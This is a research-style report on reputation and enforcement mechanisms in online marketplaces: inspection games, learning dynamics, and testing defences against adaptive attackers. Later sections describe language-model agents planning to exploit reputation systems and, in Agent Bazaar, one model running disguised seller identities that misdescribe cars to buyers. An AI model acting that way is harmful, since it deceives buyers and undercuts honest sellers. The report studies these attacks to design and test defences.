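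**Quick updates** are useful when conditions change for reasons unrelated to the score, such as a postal strike that makes late delivery a poor guide to a seller's care. A fixed weight on late delivery would keep penalizing sellers for delays they didn't cause. Quick updates are safest when sellers change their behavior little in response to the weight, and even then the site should move only partway towards each new estimate. They can also encourage restraint if sellers act through an organization that takes the site's reaction into account.

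If buyers' reports take weeks to arrive and software sellers adjust their behaviour within hours, the sellers will adapt long before the operator can refit the scoring rule. The operator then has to choose a rule that still works after they adapt.

A site can combine these policies. It might commit to the weight on ratings for a year, test changes to newer signals slowly, and remove fake reviews the day it finds them. Removing a fake doesn't change the weight on genuine reviews, so the site can act on fraud without breaking its commitment.

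Whichever policy it chooses, the site should keep a dated record of every rule it has used. For each rule, it can then check whether a different one would have done better during the periods when that rule was in force. If so, and if one large seller changed his behaviour soon after the rule was introduced, the site should investigate that seller before refitting the rule.

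## Predict whether cheating and enforcement will settle or cycle

An operator can respond to cheating by auditing sellers as well as by changing the scoring rule. How much auditing is worthwhile depends on how many sellers cheat, which in turn depends on how much the operator audits. Auditing and cheating may settle at steady levels, or they may keep swinging between high and low, as the refitted weight on ratings did.

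### An inspection game

Economists model this contest as an inspection game. Suppose a seller who cheats gains 4 if the operator doesn't audit him and loses 6 if it does. An audit costs the operator 1, and undetected cheating costs it 5 in refunds and lost customers. Each cell lists the seller's payoff first.

| | Operator audits | Operator doesn't audit |
|---|---|---|
| Seller cheats | −6, −1 | 4, −5 |
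| Seller is honest | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the operator audits everyone, all sellers are honest and the audits are wasted, but if it audits nobody, they all cheat, so the only Nash equilibrium is a mixture. When the operator audits a share y of sellers, cheating brings a seller 4(1 − y) − 6y on average, or 4 − 10y, which is zero when y is 40%. When a share x of sellers cheat, leaving a seller unaudited costs the operator 5x on average, which equals the cost of an audit when x is 20%.

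If the operator raises the seller's loss from 6 to 12, the audit rate falls to 25%, but 20% of sellers still cheat. If fewer cheated, audits would cost more than they saved, the operator would cut them, and cheating would return. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) credits the political scientist George Tsebelis with using this game to expose what he called the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. The fallacy is to treat an opponent who responds to your actions as a fixed risk, like the weather.

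The equilibrium share of cheats is the cost of an audit divided by the operator's loss from undetected cheating. Halving the cost of audits would therefore cut cheating to 10%, and a law that raised the operator's loss from 5 to 10 by making it compensate deceived buyers would have the same effect.

The operator can also escape the equilibrium by committing to an audit rate in advance. In equilibrium it loses 1 per seller, whether it audits or not. If it commits to auditing 41% of sellers, a seller who cheats loses 0.1 on average, so nobody cheats and the operator loses only 0.41 per seller. With commitment, a heavier penalty reduces the operator's loss further. If a caught seller loses 12, auditing 26% is enough, and the operator loses 0.26.

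An operator that commits to an audit rate needs a margin for error. If sellers actually gain 5 by cheating, they will all cheat at an audit rate of 41%, and the operator will lose 3.36 per seller. Auditing half of them would cost only 0.50 and would deter anyone who gains less than 6. The commitment is also hard to keep, because once nobody cheats, the audits find nothing and cutting them looks like an easy way to save money. The operator can make them harder to cut by fixing the audit budget a year ahead and publishing the number of audits.

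### Why imitation leads to cycles

Replicator dynamics describe how successful strategies spread when sellers copy whatever works for others.

In Ishikawa and Fontanari's version, a seller compares his latest result with that of another seller chosen at random. If the other did better, he may adopt the other's strategy, with a probability proportional to the difference. Auditors copy each other in the same way. In a large population, and leaving out constants that only set the pace, this gives

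rate of change of x = x(1 − x)(4 − 10y),

rate of change of y = y(1 − y)(5x − 1).

Cheating spreads while the audit rate is below 40%, and auditing spreads while more than 20% of sellers cheat. If both start at 50%, cheating falls and auditing rises until fewer than 20% of sellers cheat. Auditors who skip audits then do better than their colleagues, so the audit rate drops. Once it is below 40%, cheating becomes profitable again and increases. When cheating passes 20%, auditing recovers, and eventually both return to 50%.

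The quantity y⁴(1 − y)⁶x(1 − x)⁴ stays constant throughout the cycle, so play follows a closed loop. From this starting point, cheating swings between about 3% and 53%, and the audit rate between 19% and 64%. If play had started with 25% of sellers cheating and a 40% audit rate, cheating would have ranged only from 16% to 25%. A disturbance moves play to another loop, and nothing in Ishikawa and Fontanari's equations pulls it back, although their abstract calls the loops stable limit cycles.

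The averages over a full loop still match the equilibrium. By the second equation, log(y/(1 − y)) changes at a rate of 5x − 1. It ends the loop where it started, so 5x − 1 averages zero and x averages 20%. The same argument applied to the first equation gives an average audit rate of 40%. The operator's average cost is also still 1.

These swings can make a policy look successful even if it doesn't reduce average cheating. Suppose a market is in equilibrium when the operator raises the seller's loss from 6 to 12. By the corresponding formula, cheating first falls from 20% to about 4%. Auditing then declines and cheating climbs to about 47%, but it still averages 20% over time. An operator that judged the penalty at the low point would think it had removed nearly four fifths of cheating.

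### When chance ends the cycle

In a small market, chance can end the cycle. If only three sellers are cheating and all of them happen to be caught, the other sellers have no cheater left to imitate. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated 1,000 potential offenders and 100 inspectors, with 100,000 runs at each setting. Every run ended with either everyone cheating or no one cheating, because nobody could copy a strategy that had disappeared.

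Cheating nearly always died out when the penalty was very large or barely exceeded the gain from cheating. It was most likely to take over at penalties in between. With a large penalty, the loop brings cheating so close to zero that chance can remove the last few cheats. With a small penalty, the loop reaches a point where nearly every inspector inspects. If they all do, no inspector who skips inspections is left for the others to copy, so cheating disappears.

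An operator shouldn't set penalties by these results. In a real market, newcomers will try cheating even if nobody else does. The effect of large penalties also depends on how the simulation scales the chance of switching. This scaling makes inspectors slower to change their habits when offenders face a heavier penalty, and real auditors have no obvious reason to behave this way.

The simulations suggest that when a market has few auditors, they can change their habits much faster than a large population of sellers. If cheating starts below the level at which audits pay for themselves, the auditors may all stop before cheating rises, and then nobody remembers how to restart. The operator can prevent this by always auditing a few sellers at random, even when cheating seems rare.

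### Learning programs that chase each other

Software that learns from its results can cycle too. In a common family of methods called "follow the regularized leader", a program keeps a running total of what each action would have earned. It gives most weight to the action with the highest total, but a smoothing term slows its shift away from the others.

In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) studied two such programs in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. They assumed that the programs adjust continuously and that some equilibrium gives every action a positive probability. Under these assumptions, play from almost every starting point returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often. The two programs can use different kinds of smoothing, and one kind produces exactly the replicator equations.

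The result still applies to the inspection game, even though the game isn't zero-sum: auditing an honest seller lowers the operator's payoff by 1 without raising the seller's. Dividing the seller's payoffs by 10 and the operator's by 5, then adding to each side's payoffs amounts that depend only on the other side's choice, makes the game zero-sum without changing either side's preference between its own actions.

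The proof has three steps:

1. Consider a cloud of possible starting points, each recording how far apart the totals for the different actions are. What an action earns depends on the opponent's choices and not on the player's own, and this keeps the cloud's volume constant as it moves. If all the starting points led to one equilibrium of the totals, the cloud would have to shrink to a point.
2. A quantity like the one in the inspection game stays constant, which prevents the differences between totals from growing without limit.
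3. By a theorem that Poincaré proved in 1890, a system that preserves volume and stays within bounds keeps returning close to almost all its starting points.

If no equilibrium uses every action, the unused actions die out and play cycles among the rest. Play can settle only if the game has a single equilibrium in which each side sticks to one action.

Both programs are no-regret learners even while they cycle. After time t, the average regret of each is at most a constant divided by t. So an operator can't conclude that the contest with sellers has settled just because its detection software has good average results.

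### When play converges or spirals outward

Real programs update in steps, which can make the swings grow. At each step, a program moves in the direction that looked best at the start of the step. Because the path curves, this straight move takes it slightly outside the loop.

One standard method, multiplicative weights, multiplies the weight on each action by e^(ε × latest payoff), where ε is the step size. If both sides of the inspection game use it with ε = 0.1, a small distance from equilibrium grows by about 1% a round and doubles in about 73 rounds. With ε = 0.01, doubling takes about 7,200 rounds.

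*Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (Cheung and Piliouras, 2020) proves that under mild conditions this method can take play from very close to a mixed equilibrium to a state where each side almost always uses a single action. Play later leaves that state because the other side can exploit it, but then approaches others like it. *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* (2019) gives conditions under which play still reaches these extremes when the steps get smaller over time. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) finds that a randomized version of the method also spends almost all its time near them.

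A small change to the learning rule can make play converge instead. The optimistic version of multiplicative weights replaces the latest payoff with twice the latest payoff minus the one before, which amounts to predicting that the last change will repeat. In the inspection game with ε = 0.1, a small distance from equilibrium then halves in about 70 rounds. But Cheung and Piliouras found that in coordination games, where both sides want the same outcome, the optimistic version is chaotic and the ordinary version is stable.

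These calculations assume that each side learns what every action would have earned, but a seller usually sees only the result of what he did. In *The Harder Path*, Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2026) proved that players with only this information can still bring their actual play to an equilibrium without communicating, but slowly. The best possible error after T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/T^(1/4), compared with 1/√T if only their average play has to converge. Reducing the error to a tenth therefore takes 10,000 times as many rounds for actual play and 100 times as many for average play.

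All these methods converge only if both sides use them, and an operator can't choose how its sellers learn. It can choose how both sides learn in a simulation, as with Nash-Detect, which trains a fake-review detector against simulated spammers.

With real sellers, the operator may be able to stop the cycle by reacting quickly. In *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), offenders imitate each other gradually, but the inspector sees the current crime rate and immediately chooses the best level of enforcement for it. The model has a single stable equilibrium with some crime. For example, suppose cheating falls when the audit rate is above 40% and rises when it is below. If the operator always sets its audit rate at twice the current share of cheats, cheating settles at 20%.

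If the operator instead set the audit rate at eight times the share of cheats, cheating would settle at 5% and the operator's cost would fall to 0.55. The operator would have to commit to this rule, because at 5% the audits cost more than they save. Either rule also needs a prompt and accurate measure of cheating. If the figures arrive late, the operator will keep raising the audit rate after cheating has begun to fall, and the cycle can return.

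### When nobody wants to keep the records

So far, the operator has handled enforcement. In a peer-to-peer network, where users send files directly to each other, the users have to do it themselves. *Evolutionary Stability of Reputation Management System in Peer to Peer Networks* (Goswami and Gupta, 2017) cites a report that nearly 70% of users on one such network, Gnutella, shared nothing. A follow-up five years later found that 85% did.

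The model has three kinds of users. Record keepers check reputations and share only with people who share. Unconditional sharers share with everyone without checking, and free riders share nothing. In the main simulations, receiving a file is worth 8, sharing one lowers the sharer's payoff by 3, and sharing with a record keeper improves a user's reputation by an amount worth 4.

When record keepers make up more than 3/(8 + 4), or 25%, of users, unconditional sharers do better than free riders. But if keeping reputation records lowers a user's payoff by 2, record keepers do better than unconditional sharers only while more than two thirds of users are free riders. When free riding is rarer, the benefit of keeping records is less than 2, so users stop keeping them, even though record keeping keeps free riding rare.

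Goswami and Gupta simulated 10,000 users who imitated more successful ones. In one run, 60% began as record keepers, 20% as free riders and 20% as unconditional sharers. Free riders fell below 10% while unconditional sharers rose above 70%. The share of record keepers then dropped below 25%, and free riding spread to everyone. Starting with 90% record keepers only delayed the collapse. Free riders almost vanished, users stopped keeping records, and a few who tried free riding again were enough to bring down the network.

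When keeping records cost nothing, free riders died out in every run, and the starting shares determined the final mix of record keepers and unconditional sharers. With a cost of 2, all the starting shares tested led to universal free riding. The cost of keeping records therefore mattered more than how many people kept them at the start.

*Understanding recurrent crime as system-immanent collective behavior* (Perc, Donnay and Helbing, 2013) simulates a similar contest between criminals, inspectors and ordinary people who interact only with their neighbours. When inspection costs were low or moderate and crime was not too tempting, crime kept breaking out and receding. When both inspection costs and temptation were high, criminals took over. In Goswami and Gupta's model, users can meet anyone, and universal free riding is stable because a lone record keeper among free riders bears the cost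 of keeping records but finds nobody to share with.

Goswami and Gupta propose charging every user a fee each round and dividing the proceeds among the users who keep records. Universal record keeping is stable if the fee exceeds the cost of keeping records. When everybody keeps records, each user gets the whole fee back. In their simulations, record keeping spread to all users even when only 0.2% kept records at the start. But the network has to know who is really keeping records, and they leave that problem to future work.

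A marketplace that calculates scores centrally removes most of this effort, but buyers still have to read the scores and write reviews. As fraud becomes rarer, both seem less worthwhile. The operator may need to pay for reviews or show scores prominently even when complaints are few.

### When the operator earns money from cheats

An operator that takes a commission on every sale earns it even when the seller cheats. *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin, 2025) examines how accurate such an operator would want its scores to be.

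In the model, a platform gives each seller a good or bad label. A good seller gets the good label with probability t and a bad seller with probability f. A buyer gains r from a good seller and loses 1 to a bad one. The good seller also gains r, the bad seller gains 1, and each pays a commission of c. Buyers know t, f and the share of good sellers, and buy whenever they expect to gain. Sellers gradually imitate whichever type earns more.

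If nearly all sellers are good, buyers ignore the labels, and bad sellers earn more because 1 is greater than r. Bad sellers spread until buyers become wary of the bad label. If they spread further, buyers accept only the good label. Good sellers then earn more as long as

t(r − c) > f(1 − c).

The market therefore settles where buyers are indifferent to buying from a seller with a bad label, and half of them do. The share of good sellers at that point is

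(1 − f) / (r(1 − t) + 1 − f).

It settles instead of cycling because buyers respond at once to any change in the mix of sellers.

For example, suppose r is 0.8, c is 0.3 and 90% of good sellers get the good label:

| Bad sellers who get the good label | Share of sellers who are bad | Visits that end in a sale | Buyer's average gain per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.2% | 91.7% | 0.65 |
| 30% | 10.3% | 91.9% | 0.62 |
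| 60% | 16.7% | 92.5% | 0.50 |
| 65% | – | 0% | 0 |

As the platform lets more bad sellers pass, its revenue rises slightly and buyers gain less, until f reaches about 64%. Beyond that, good sellers can't compete and buyers stop buying. A platform that increases its income by relaxing its standards may see no sign of trouble in its sales figures before trade collapses.

If accuracy is free, the platform profits most by giving every good seller the good label, and its profit doesn't depend on how many bad sellers also get it, as long as that number stays below the limit. Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin then assumed that changing the accuracy costs money and that, without any spending, 60% of good sellers and 40% of bad ones get the good label. Over a wide range of settings, the most profitable policy raised both percentages, which means the platform would spend money both to help good sellers and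 to make bad ones harder to recognize.

The results changed when the platform could choose its commission. In the numerical examples, it usually chose a high one, often above 80% of what a good seller gains from a sale. A high commission hurts good sellers most because their margins are thinner, so the platform needed more accurate labels to keep them. The added accuracy benefited buyers at the sellers' expense.

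The model omits several things that might restrain a platform, such as repeat customers who remember a fraud. Its labels also carry no history, and sellers can't game them. But the inspection game leads to a similar conclusion about incentives. If commission on fraudulent sales cuts the operator's loss from undetected cheating to 2 from 5, the equilibrium share of cheats rises from 20% to 50%. If the loss falls below 1, the operator has no reason to audit anyone. Making the operator refund its commission and part of the buyer's loss would correct this incentive more reliably than asking it to audit more.

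### Helping those who help others

Some communities enforce good behaviour without penalties or audits. Their members help those who have helped others and refuse those who haven't, which biologists call indirect reciprocity. Whether it lasts depends on the assessment rule, which determines how each act changes a member's reputation.

Suppose a member loses 1 by helping and the person he helps gains 2. In every period, each member meets one person who needs help and one who could provide it. The discount factor is 0.9, and a member's record shows only his latest act. If others help only members with good records, a member who refuses to help gives up help next period that is worth 1.8 to him now. That is more than the 1 he would lose by helping, so he helps.

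*Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) studies a simple rule under which helping anyone improves a member's reputation and refusing anyone lowers it. A member who refuses to help a known cheat saves 1 but loses 1.8 next period, so he does better to help. If all members reason this way, they help everyone, and cheats can exploit them. Record keepers in the peer-to-peer network faced the same problem, because they lost more by punishing cheats than by ignoring the records.

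The remedy is to let members refuse a person with a bad record without losing their own good one. Refusing a cheat then saves 1 and does not hurt the member's reputation, so cheats get no help. In *How Should We Define Goodness?*, Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2004) searched 4,096 combinations of assessment rules and ways of acting on them. They found eight that sustained a high level of cooperation and resisted invasion by other strategies. Under all eight, helping a good person earns a good reputation, refusing a good person earns a bad one, and a good member may refuse a bad person without penalty. The eight differ in how they judge members who help bad people and bad members who deal with each other.

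Mistaken reports weaken the incentive to help. If a share e of reports is wrong, helping raises a member's chance of a good record by only 1 − 2e. In the example, helping is worthwhile only if 1.8(1 − 2e) is at least 1, so at most about 22% of reports can be wrong. If 10% are wrong, at least 69% of members must also act on the records.

Lies can do more damage than random mistakes. A member who can buy a false good report for less than 1, the cost of helping, will never help anyone. A false bad report can deprive its victim of help worth 1.8. Only the two people involved may know what happened, so the operator needs independent evidence, such as a delivery record.

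The eight rules also rely on everyone seeing the same reputations. Suppose Alice wrongly believes that Bob is a cheat and refuses to help him. Carol, who knows that Bob is honest, thinks badly of Alice and refuses to help her. Alice's friends then think badly of Carol, and a single mistake can divide the whole group. In *Indirect Reciprocity with Private, Noisy, and Incomplete Information*, Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) found that most of the eight rules stopped being stable when members formed their own opinions and sometimes misjudged what they saw. A central score prevents these disagreements, but everyone then shares its mistakes.

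Learning agents first have to discover what a good reputation means. In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) trained agents by Q-learning. The agents had to coordinate on how to treat each reputation label and, in some experiments, on which acts should earn it. They often settled into habits that produced little cooperation. Adding some agents that always followed a good rule helped. So did rewarding each learner partly for how well its strategy would do against a copy of itself, and the two changes worked especially well together.

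Those agents started without knowing what the labels meant. The language models in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* understood a reputation score from the start, so learning what the labels mean is probably a smaller obstacle for them, but the incentive problem remains. An operator could adapt the first remedy by running some accounts that always reward good conduct, but it can't decide what rewards other people's agents pursue.

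### Conditions that favour each outcome

The table separates proofs from simulations. A proof holds only under its model's assumptions, and a simulation's results hold only for the settings tested.

| Outcome | Condition | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Settling | The operator commits to enough audits to make cheating unprofitable | Proof, by the calculation in the inspection game |
| Settling | Offenders adapt gradually, and the inspector responds at once to the current crime rate | Proof, in *Inspection and crime prevention* |
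| Settling | Buyers respond at once, and labels favour good sellers enough to offset their thinner margins | Proof, by Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin |
| Settling | Both sides of a zero-sum game use optimistic updates | Proof, as Cheung and Piliouras report |
| Settling | Record keepers share a fee that exceeds the cost of keeping records | Proof that universal record keeping is stable, and simulation that users reach it, by Goswami and Gupta |
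| Cycling | Both sides adjust continuously and the equilibrium is mixed | Proof for zero-sum games and rescaled versions of them, by Mertikopoulos and colleagues |
| Cycling with growing swings | Both sides use ordinary multiplicative weights in separate steps | Proof for zero-sum games, by Cheung and Piliouras |
| Cycling | Neighbours imitate each other, with low or moderate inspection costs and temptation | Simulation, by Perc and colleagues |
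| Collapse | Users bear the cost of keeping records and get nothing in return | Proof that universal free riding is stable, and simulation that users reach it, by Goswami and Gupta |
| Collapse | Too many bad sellers get good labels | Proof, by Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin |
| Collapse | Inspectors are few, cheating starts out rare and nobody tries a strategy that has died out | Simulation, supported by analysis of a limiting case, by Ishikawa and Fontanari |
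| Collapse | Members form private opinions and often misjudge what they see | Simulation, by Hilbe and colleagues |

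## Test the mechanism against attackers that learn

Proofs about reputation mechanisms rest on assumptions that a real marketplace only partly meets, so an operator should also test its own rules. It can simulate the market, add dishonest agents and measure the harm they do. The result means little unless those agents can change their methods when the mechanism blocks them.

### Why tests against fixed attacks mislead

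Researchers usually choose the attacks before the test begins. In the papers that Hazard and Singh surveyed, one of the most common test attackers cheats with a fixed probability. It never learns that cheating may be more profitable after a run of good ratings. A mechanism can stop this attacker and still fail against a seller who learns this.

*Evaluating Reputation Management Schemes of Internet of Vehicles* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2019) compares fixed and learning attackers in a simulated network of connected cars. The cars report traffic jams and accidents to a central server, which passes the reports on to other drivers. Of the 100,000 cars, 100 send reports of events that didn't happen. Each report starts with a score equal to its sender's reputation and loses a point each time another car finds nothing there. When the score reaches zero, the server deletes the report and lowers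 the sender's reputation. The server expels any car whose reputation reaches zero, but a dishonest owner then returns under a new account.

The dishonest cars start with different rates of lying, from 1 to 100 false reports per 5,000 seconds. A returning owner looks at how long each group's false reports have stayed up in total, then picks at random among the rates that did better than average. Tian and colleagues ran this with three starting reputations for new cars. Each time, the attackers settled on a single rate, either 91, 93 or 97. The damage grew as they learned, but hardly grew in a comparison run where they kept their original rates.

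The attackers did more damage when new cars started with more reputation, but their behavior also took longer to settle, because the server expelled them less often. A short test may therefore underestimate the damage by the largest amount when the rules are most lenient.

All three final rates were close to the maximum of 100, so the attackers might have done more damage if the simulation had let them lie more often. Tian and colleagues also measured how long false reports stayed up, which doesn't show how many drivers took a worse route because of them. Only the attackers learned in this test, while the server's rules stayed the same.

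### A test procedure

Suppose a marketplace wants to test a new ranking of sellers. It can proceed as follows:

1. State the attacker's goal, budget and knowledge. For example, he wants to get 30 products into the top ten search results for a month, has $5,000 to spend and knows the published rule but not which orders the site will inspect. The operator should repeat the test with an attacker who knows everything, because secrets leak.
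2. Keep the defence fixed and let the attacker adapt. He should start again from several different positions, and the search should continue until new attempts stop doing better. Telling a language model to game the rule isn't enough. In the complaint-penalty experiments by Yang and colleagues, merchants who tried to stay just below the threshold overshot it.
3. Let the defence adapt to the attacks found so far, then let the attacker try again, and keep alternating. The defence should keep training on old attacks so that it doesn't become vulnerable to them again. Since the two sides may cycle, the operator should look at the worst damage over many later rounds as well as the damage in the last one.
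4. Measure the damage to decisions, such as how many buyers chose a worse product and how much they lost. The operator should run the same market without attackers for comparison and count the sales that honest sellers lose to the defence. It can also report what an attack costs, as Ramji and colleagues did for their simulated attackers.
5. Test the finished defence against kinds of attack that it never met in training, and let those attackers adapt too.

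The simulation must also give agents a reason to want a good reputation. Hazard and Singh note that the ART testbed, a simulated art-appraisal market that researchers use to compare reputation systems, doesn't always do this. If a good score brings no extra income, a test can't show whether the risk of losing that score deters cheating.

### Catching most fakes but missing most of the manipulation

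Dou, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Spammer Detection by Nash Reinforcement Learning*, built Nash-Detect, a fake-review detector that learns at the same time as a simulated spammer. Researchers had usually judged such detectors by measures like recall, the share of fakes that a detector catches. Dou and colleagues instead estimated how much the remaining fakes raised a business's revenue. They used a formula from an earlier study of the review site Yelp:

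effect = 0.035 × (rise in average rating) + 0.036 × (rise in average rating from elite reviewers).

Elite reviewers are people the site recognizes for writing many high-quality reviews. A business may have only a few elite reviews, so a single fake one can change their average rating a lot.

For example, suppose a restaurant has 100 reviews that average 3.5 stars. Five of them come from elite reviewers and average 3 stars. A spammer adds 100 five-star reviews, ten of them from elite accounts:

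| Fakes that the site removes | Recall | Remaining effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.074 |
| The 90 from ordinary accounts | 90% | 0.053 |
| The 10 from elite accounts | 10% | 0.025 |

Catching 90% of the fakes leaves 71% of the manipulation in place. The site would remove much more of the manipulation by catching only the ten elite fakes.

In Dou and colleagues' game, the spammer tries to maximize the total effect on the businesses he promotes, and the detector tries to minimize it. The spammer chooses how often to use each of five attack strategies, four of which use elite accounts and one of which uses new accounts. The detector chooses how much weight to give each of five existing detection programs, and a review's suspicion score is the weighted sum of their outputs.

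They trained both sides over 50 rounds. In each round:

1. The spammer draws a strategy for each business according to its current probabilities and posts the fakes.
2. The detector scores every review, and the site removes the most suspicious 1%.
3. The simulation calculates the effect of the fakes that remain.
4. The spammer shifts towards the strategies whose surviving fakes had the most effect. The detector adjusts its weights so that it would have given higher scores to the fakes it missed, and the most damaging ones count most.

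The experiments used three sets of Yelp reviews. Dou and colleagues took out the reviews already labelled as spam and added their own fakes:

| Dataset | Original reviews | Businesses promoted | Elite accounts the spammer controlled | Fake reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YelpChi | 67,395 | 30 of 201 | 100 | 450 |
| YelpNYC | 359,052 | 120 of 923 | 400 | 1,800 |
| YelpZip | 608,598 | 600 of 5,044 | 700 | 9,000 |

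They first tested the five detection programs separately. With four of them, raising recall from 0 to 80% reduced the effect on revenue only slightly. The fifth, Fraudar, looks for unusually dense groups of accounts and businesses. On YelpChi it did much better than the others against some attacks and no better against the rest:

| Attack | Effect with Fraudar | Effect with the other four programs |
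|---|---|---|
| Elite accounts, strategy 1 | 1.42 | 4.89–4.91 |
| Elite accounts, strategy 2 | 4.90 | 4.90–4.91 |
| Elite accounts, strategy 3 | 3.07 | 4.90–4.91 |
| Elite accounts, strategy 4 | 4.90 | 4.90–4.91 |
| New accounts | 0.58 | 0.53–0.59 |

An operator that tested only strategy 1 would conclude that Fraudar cuts manipulation by about 70% compared with the other programs. But a spammer who could try all four strategies would soon find one against which Fraudar works no better than the others.

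During training, the spammer learned that new accounts achieved little, but kept shifting among the four elite strategies. The detector's weights settled anyway, and the manipulation stayed below the worst case for any single program.

Dou and colleagues then gave the spammer a new set of accounts and had him use all five strategies equally often. Nash-Detect allowed less manipulation on average than any single detector on YelpChi and YelpNYC, but Fraudar did better on YelpZip. The new YelpZip accounts included more with over 100 reviews, which made the dense groups easier for Fraudar to spot. So changing the accounts changed which detector was best, even though the strategies and the promoted businesses stayed the same.

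The test assumed that human inspectors would check every suspicious review and never delete a genuine one, so it didn't penalize the detector for flagging honest reviewers. On YelpZip, the inspectors would have had to read about 6,000 reviews. Dou and colleagues also repeated the training with one attack strategy left out, but didn't test the detector against it. None of the attacks varied the wording of the reviews, which a spammer with a language model can now do cheaply.

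### Attackers modelled on real sellers

A simulated spammer may not behave like the sellers an operator faces. In *Reinforcement Mechanism Design for Fraudulent Behaviour in E-Commerce*, Cai, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues therefore built a model of sellers from three months of records on 50,000 sellers at a large Chinese shopping site. The site showed successful sellers to more buyers, so some faked orders to look successful.

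Cai and colleagues trained a neural network to use the previous 64 days of a seller's history to predict how many orders he would fake. On new data, its predictions of whether a seller would fake any orders were right 82% of the time. Guessing would have been right half the time, because they had chosen equal numbers of sellers who did and didn't. The network was still right 80% of the time without any information about a seller's past fakes.

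Cai and colleagues used these predicted sellers to test different rules for deciding which sellers buyers see. The sellers faked orders under every simple rule, but they faked far fewer under two rules that earlier research had designed to make faking unprofitable. A rule that didn't account for faking earned more from genuine sales than those two rules or the site's own rule. Cai and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to search for a better rule, and the one they found earned the most. An operator that judged these rules by revenue alone could therefore choose one that encouraged more fraud.

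The main weakness is that the network learned how sellers behaved under the site's old rule, so its 82% accuracy doesn't show how well it would predict their response to a new one. Cai and colleagues suggest repeatedly introducing a rule, collecting new data, retraining the network and looking for a better rule. Orders also counted as fake in the records only if they were linked to buyers the site regularly penalized, so sellers who had avoided detection looked honest.

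In *Reinforcement Mechanism Design for e-commerce* (2018), the same researchers let the sellers learn. Each of 200 sellers adjusted his price by one of four methods, ranging from mostly repeating whatever had earned the most to more sophisticated trial and error. The operator also learned how to divide buyers' attention among them. The operator's learned rule earned more revenue than two simpler rules against each kind of seller and against a mixture of all four. A standard reinforcement-learning method failed to converge with this many sellers, so a poor result may be due to the operator's learning method even if a good rule exists.

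These sellers could change only their prices and had no way to cheat. But an operator could combine the two approaches by starting its simulated sellers with habits learned from real records and then letting them adapt to the new rule.

### One language model behind several sellers

The models' stated plans in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* suggest which attacks to test early. Apart from identity resets and cheating on exit, the most common plan was to exploit the first rounds, before feedback had built up (43.4%). Fewer planned to behave well on cheap items and cheat on expensive ones (23.2%) or to exploit late reports (16.2%).

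*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) tests what happens when a single dishonest language model controls several sellers. The simulated market has 12 used-car sellers and 12 buyers, all played by language models, and runs for 50 rounds. The dishonest model controls three, six or nine of the sellers and writes their listings in different styles so that they don't look related. It sells only poor cars, worth $5,000 each, and describes them as better ones. A buyer who pays $30,000 for one loses $25,000.

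Buyers see up to five listings at a time. In the main results, they also see each seller's reputation, which is the share of positive votes among the last ten. When a false identity's reputation falls below 0.3, the dishonest model replaces it with a new one that starts at 0.8.

With three false identities, the dishonest model took less than 5% of all revenue. With nine, it took 10–17%, depending on which model played the buyers. Buyers became more cautious, and the number of bids fell from about ten a round to six. Counting only the dishonest model's revenue would miss these lost sales. Honest sellers had nearly perfect reputations, while false identities averaged 0.4 to 0.5, but buyers didn't consistently use this difference.

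Karten and colleagues tried two defences:

- They told buyers that some sellers lie, gave them typical prices for each quality of car and asked them to compare each listing with the seller's reputation and their own past purchases. With six false identities and Gemini 3 Flash as the buyers, this cut the dishonest model's share of revenue by about 30%, with little change in trading. Buyers went from large losses to nearly breaking even.
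- They trained a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, by reinforcement learning to act as a careful buyer. As it improved, the number of false identities rose from three to about seven. Its detection rate rose from 88% to 92%, and its rate of buying from false identities was 11%.

The gain from training is hard to judge. The detection rate varied between 87% and 95% over the seven training rounds, so a rise of four points could be chance. The market also became harder during those rounds, which would hide some improvement. The trained buyer bought from honest sellers only 17–33% of the time, so its caution may have hurt them too.

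*Agent Bazaar* also gives each model an overall score, which training raised from 0.47 to 0.79. But that score includes profits, bankruptcies and price swings from a separate simulation of price wars, so it doesn't measure protection against false identities.

The dishonest model adapted less than a real attacker might. Its rule for replacing identities was fixed, even though a new identity started with a score of 0.8, already better than an old one with 0.7. A model that could choose when to replace its identities might do so much sooner, and buyers would then see fewer low scores to warn them. Karten and colleagues acknowledge that they trained against a fixed copy of the original model and didn't test opponents that keep adapting. A stronger test would let the dishonest model choose when to replace an identity and learn from the result, and would also vary the starting score.

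### Four measurements of the score

Measuring damage shows how much an attack hurts buyers, but it may not show what is wrong with the score. Hazard and Singh, in *Macau*, propose four measurements that can help. They simulate an agent that repeatedly chooses whether to do another agent a favour. For each reputation that the agent could have, a program finds its most profitable plan and calculates its next reputation. If the next reputation is the same as the current one, it is a fixed point. The operator can then measure:

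- Unambiguity: each type of agent should have exactly one fixed point. With two, its final reputation could depend on where it started.
- Monotonicity: agents that are better to deal with in the long run should end up with better reputations.
- Convergence: errors in a reputation should shrink quickly. Near the fixed point, each dealing multiplies the remaining error by the slope of the curve that relates the next reputation to the current one. With a slope of 0.9, cutting the error to a tenth takes 22 dealings, but with a slope of 0.1 it takes only one.
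- Accuracy: the next reputation should be close to the fixed point whatever the current one is. Hazard and Singh average this distance over all starting reputations, as a share of the full range. An average of 0 would mean that a single dealing corrects any error.

They tested several published mechanisms and reported these approximate averages:

| Mechanism | One fixed point? | Better agents end higher? | Slope | Average error |
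|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of good ratings, with income proportional to it | Yes | No, all end alike | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Share of good ratings, with income rising more steeply | Yes | Yes | 0 or 0.9 | 0.40 |
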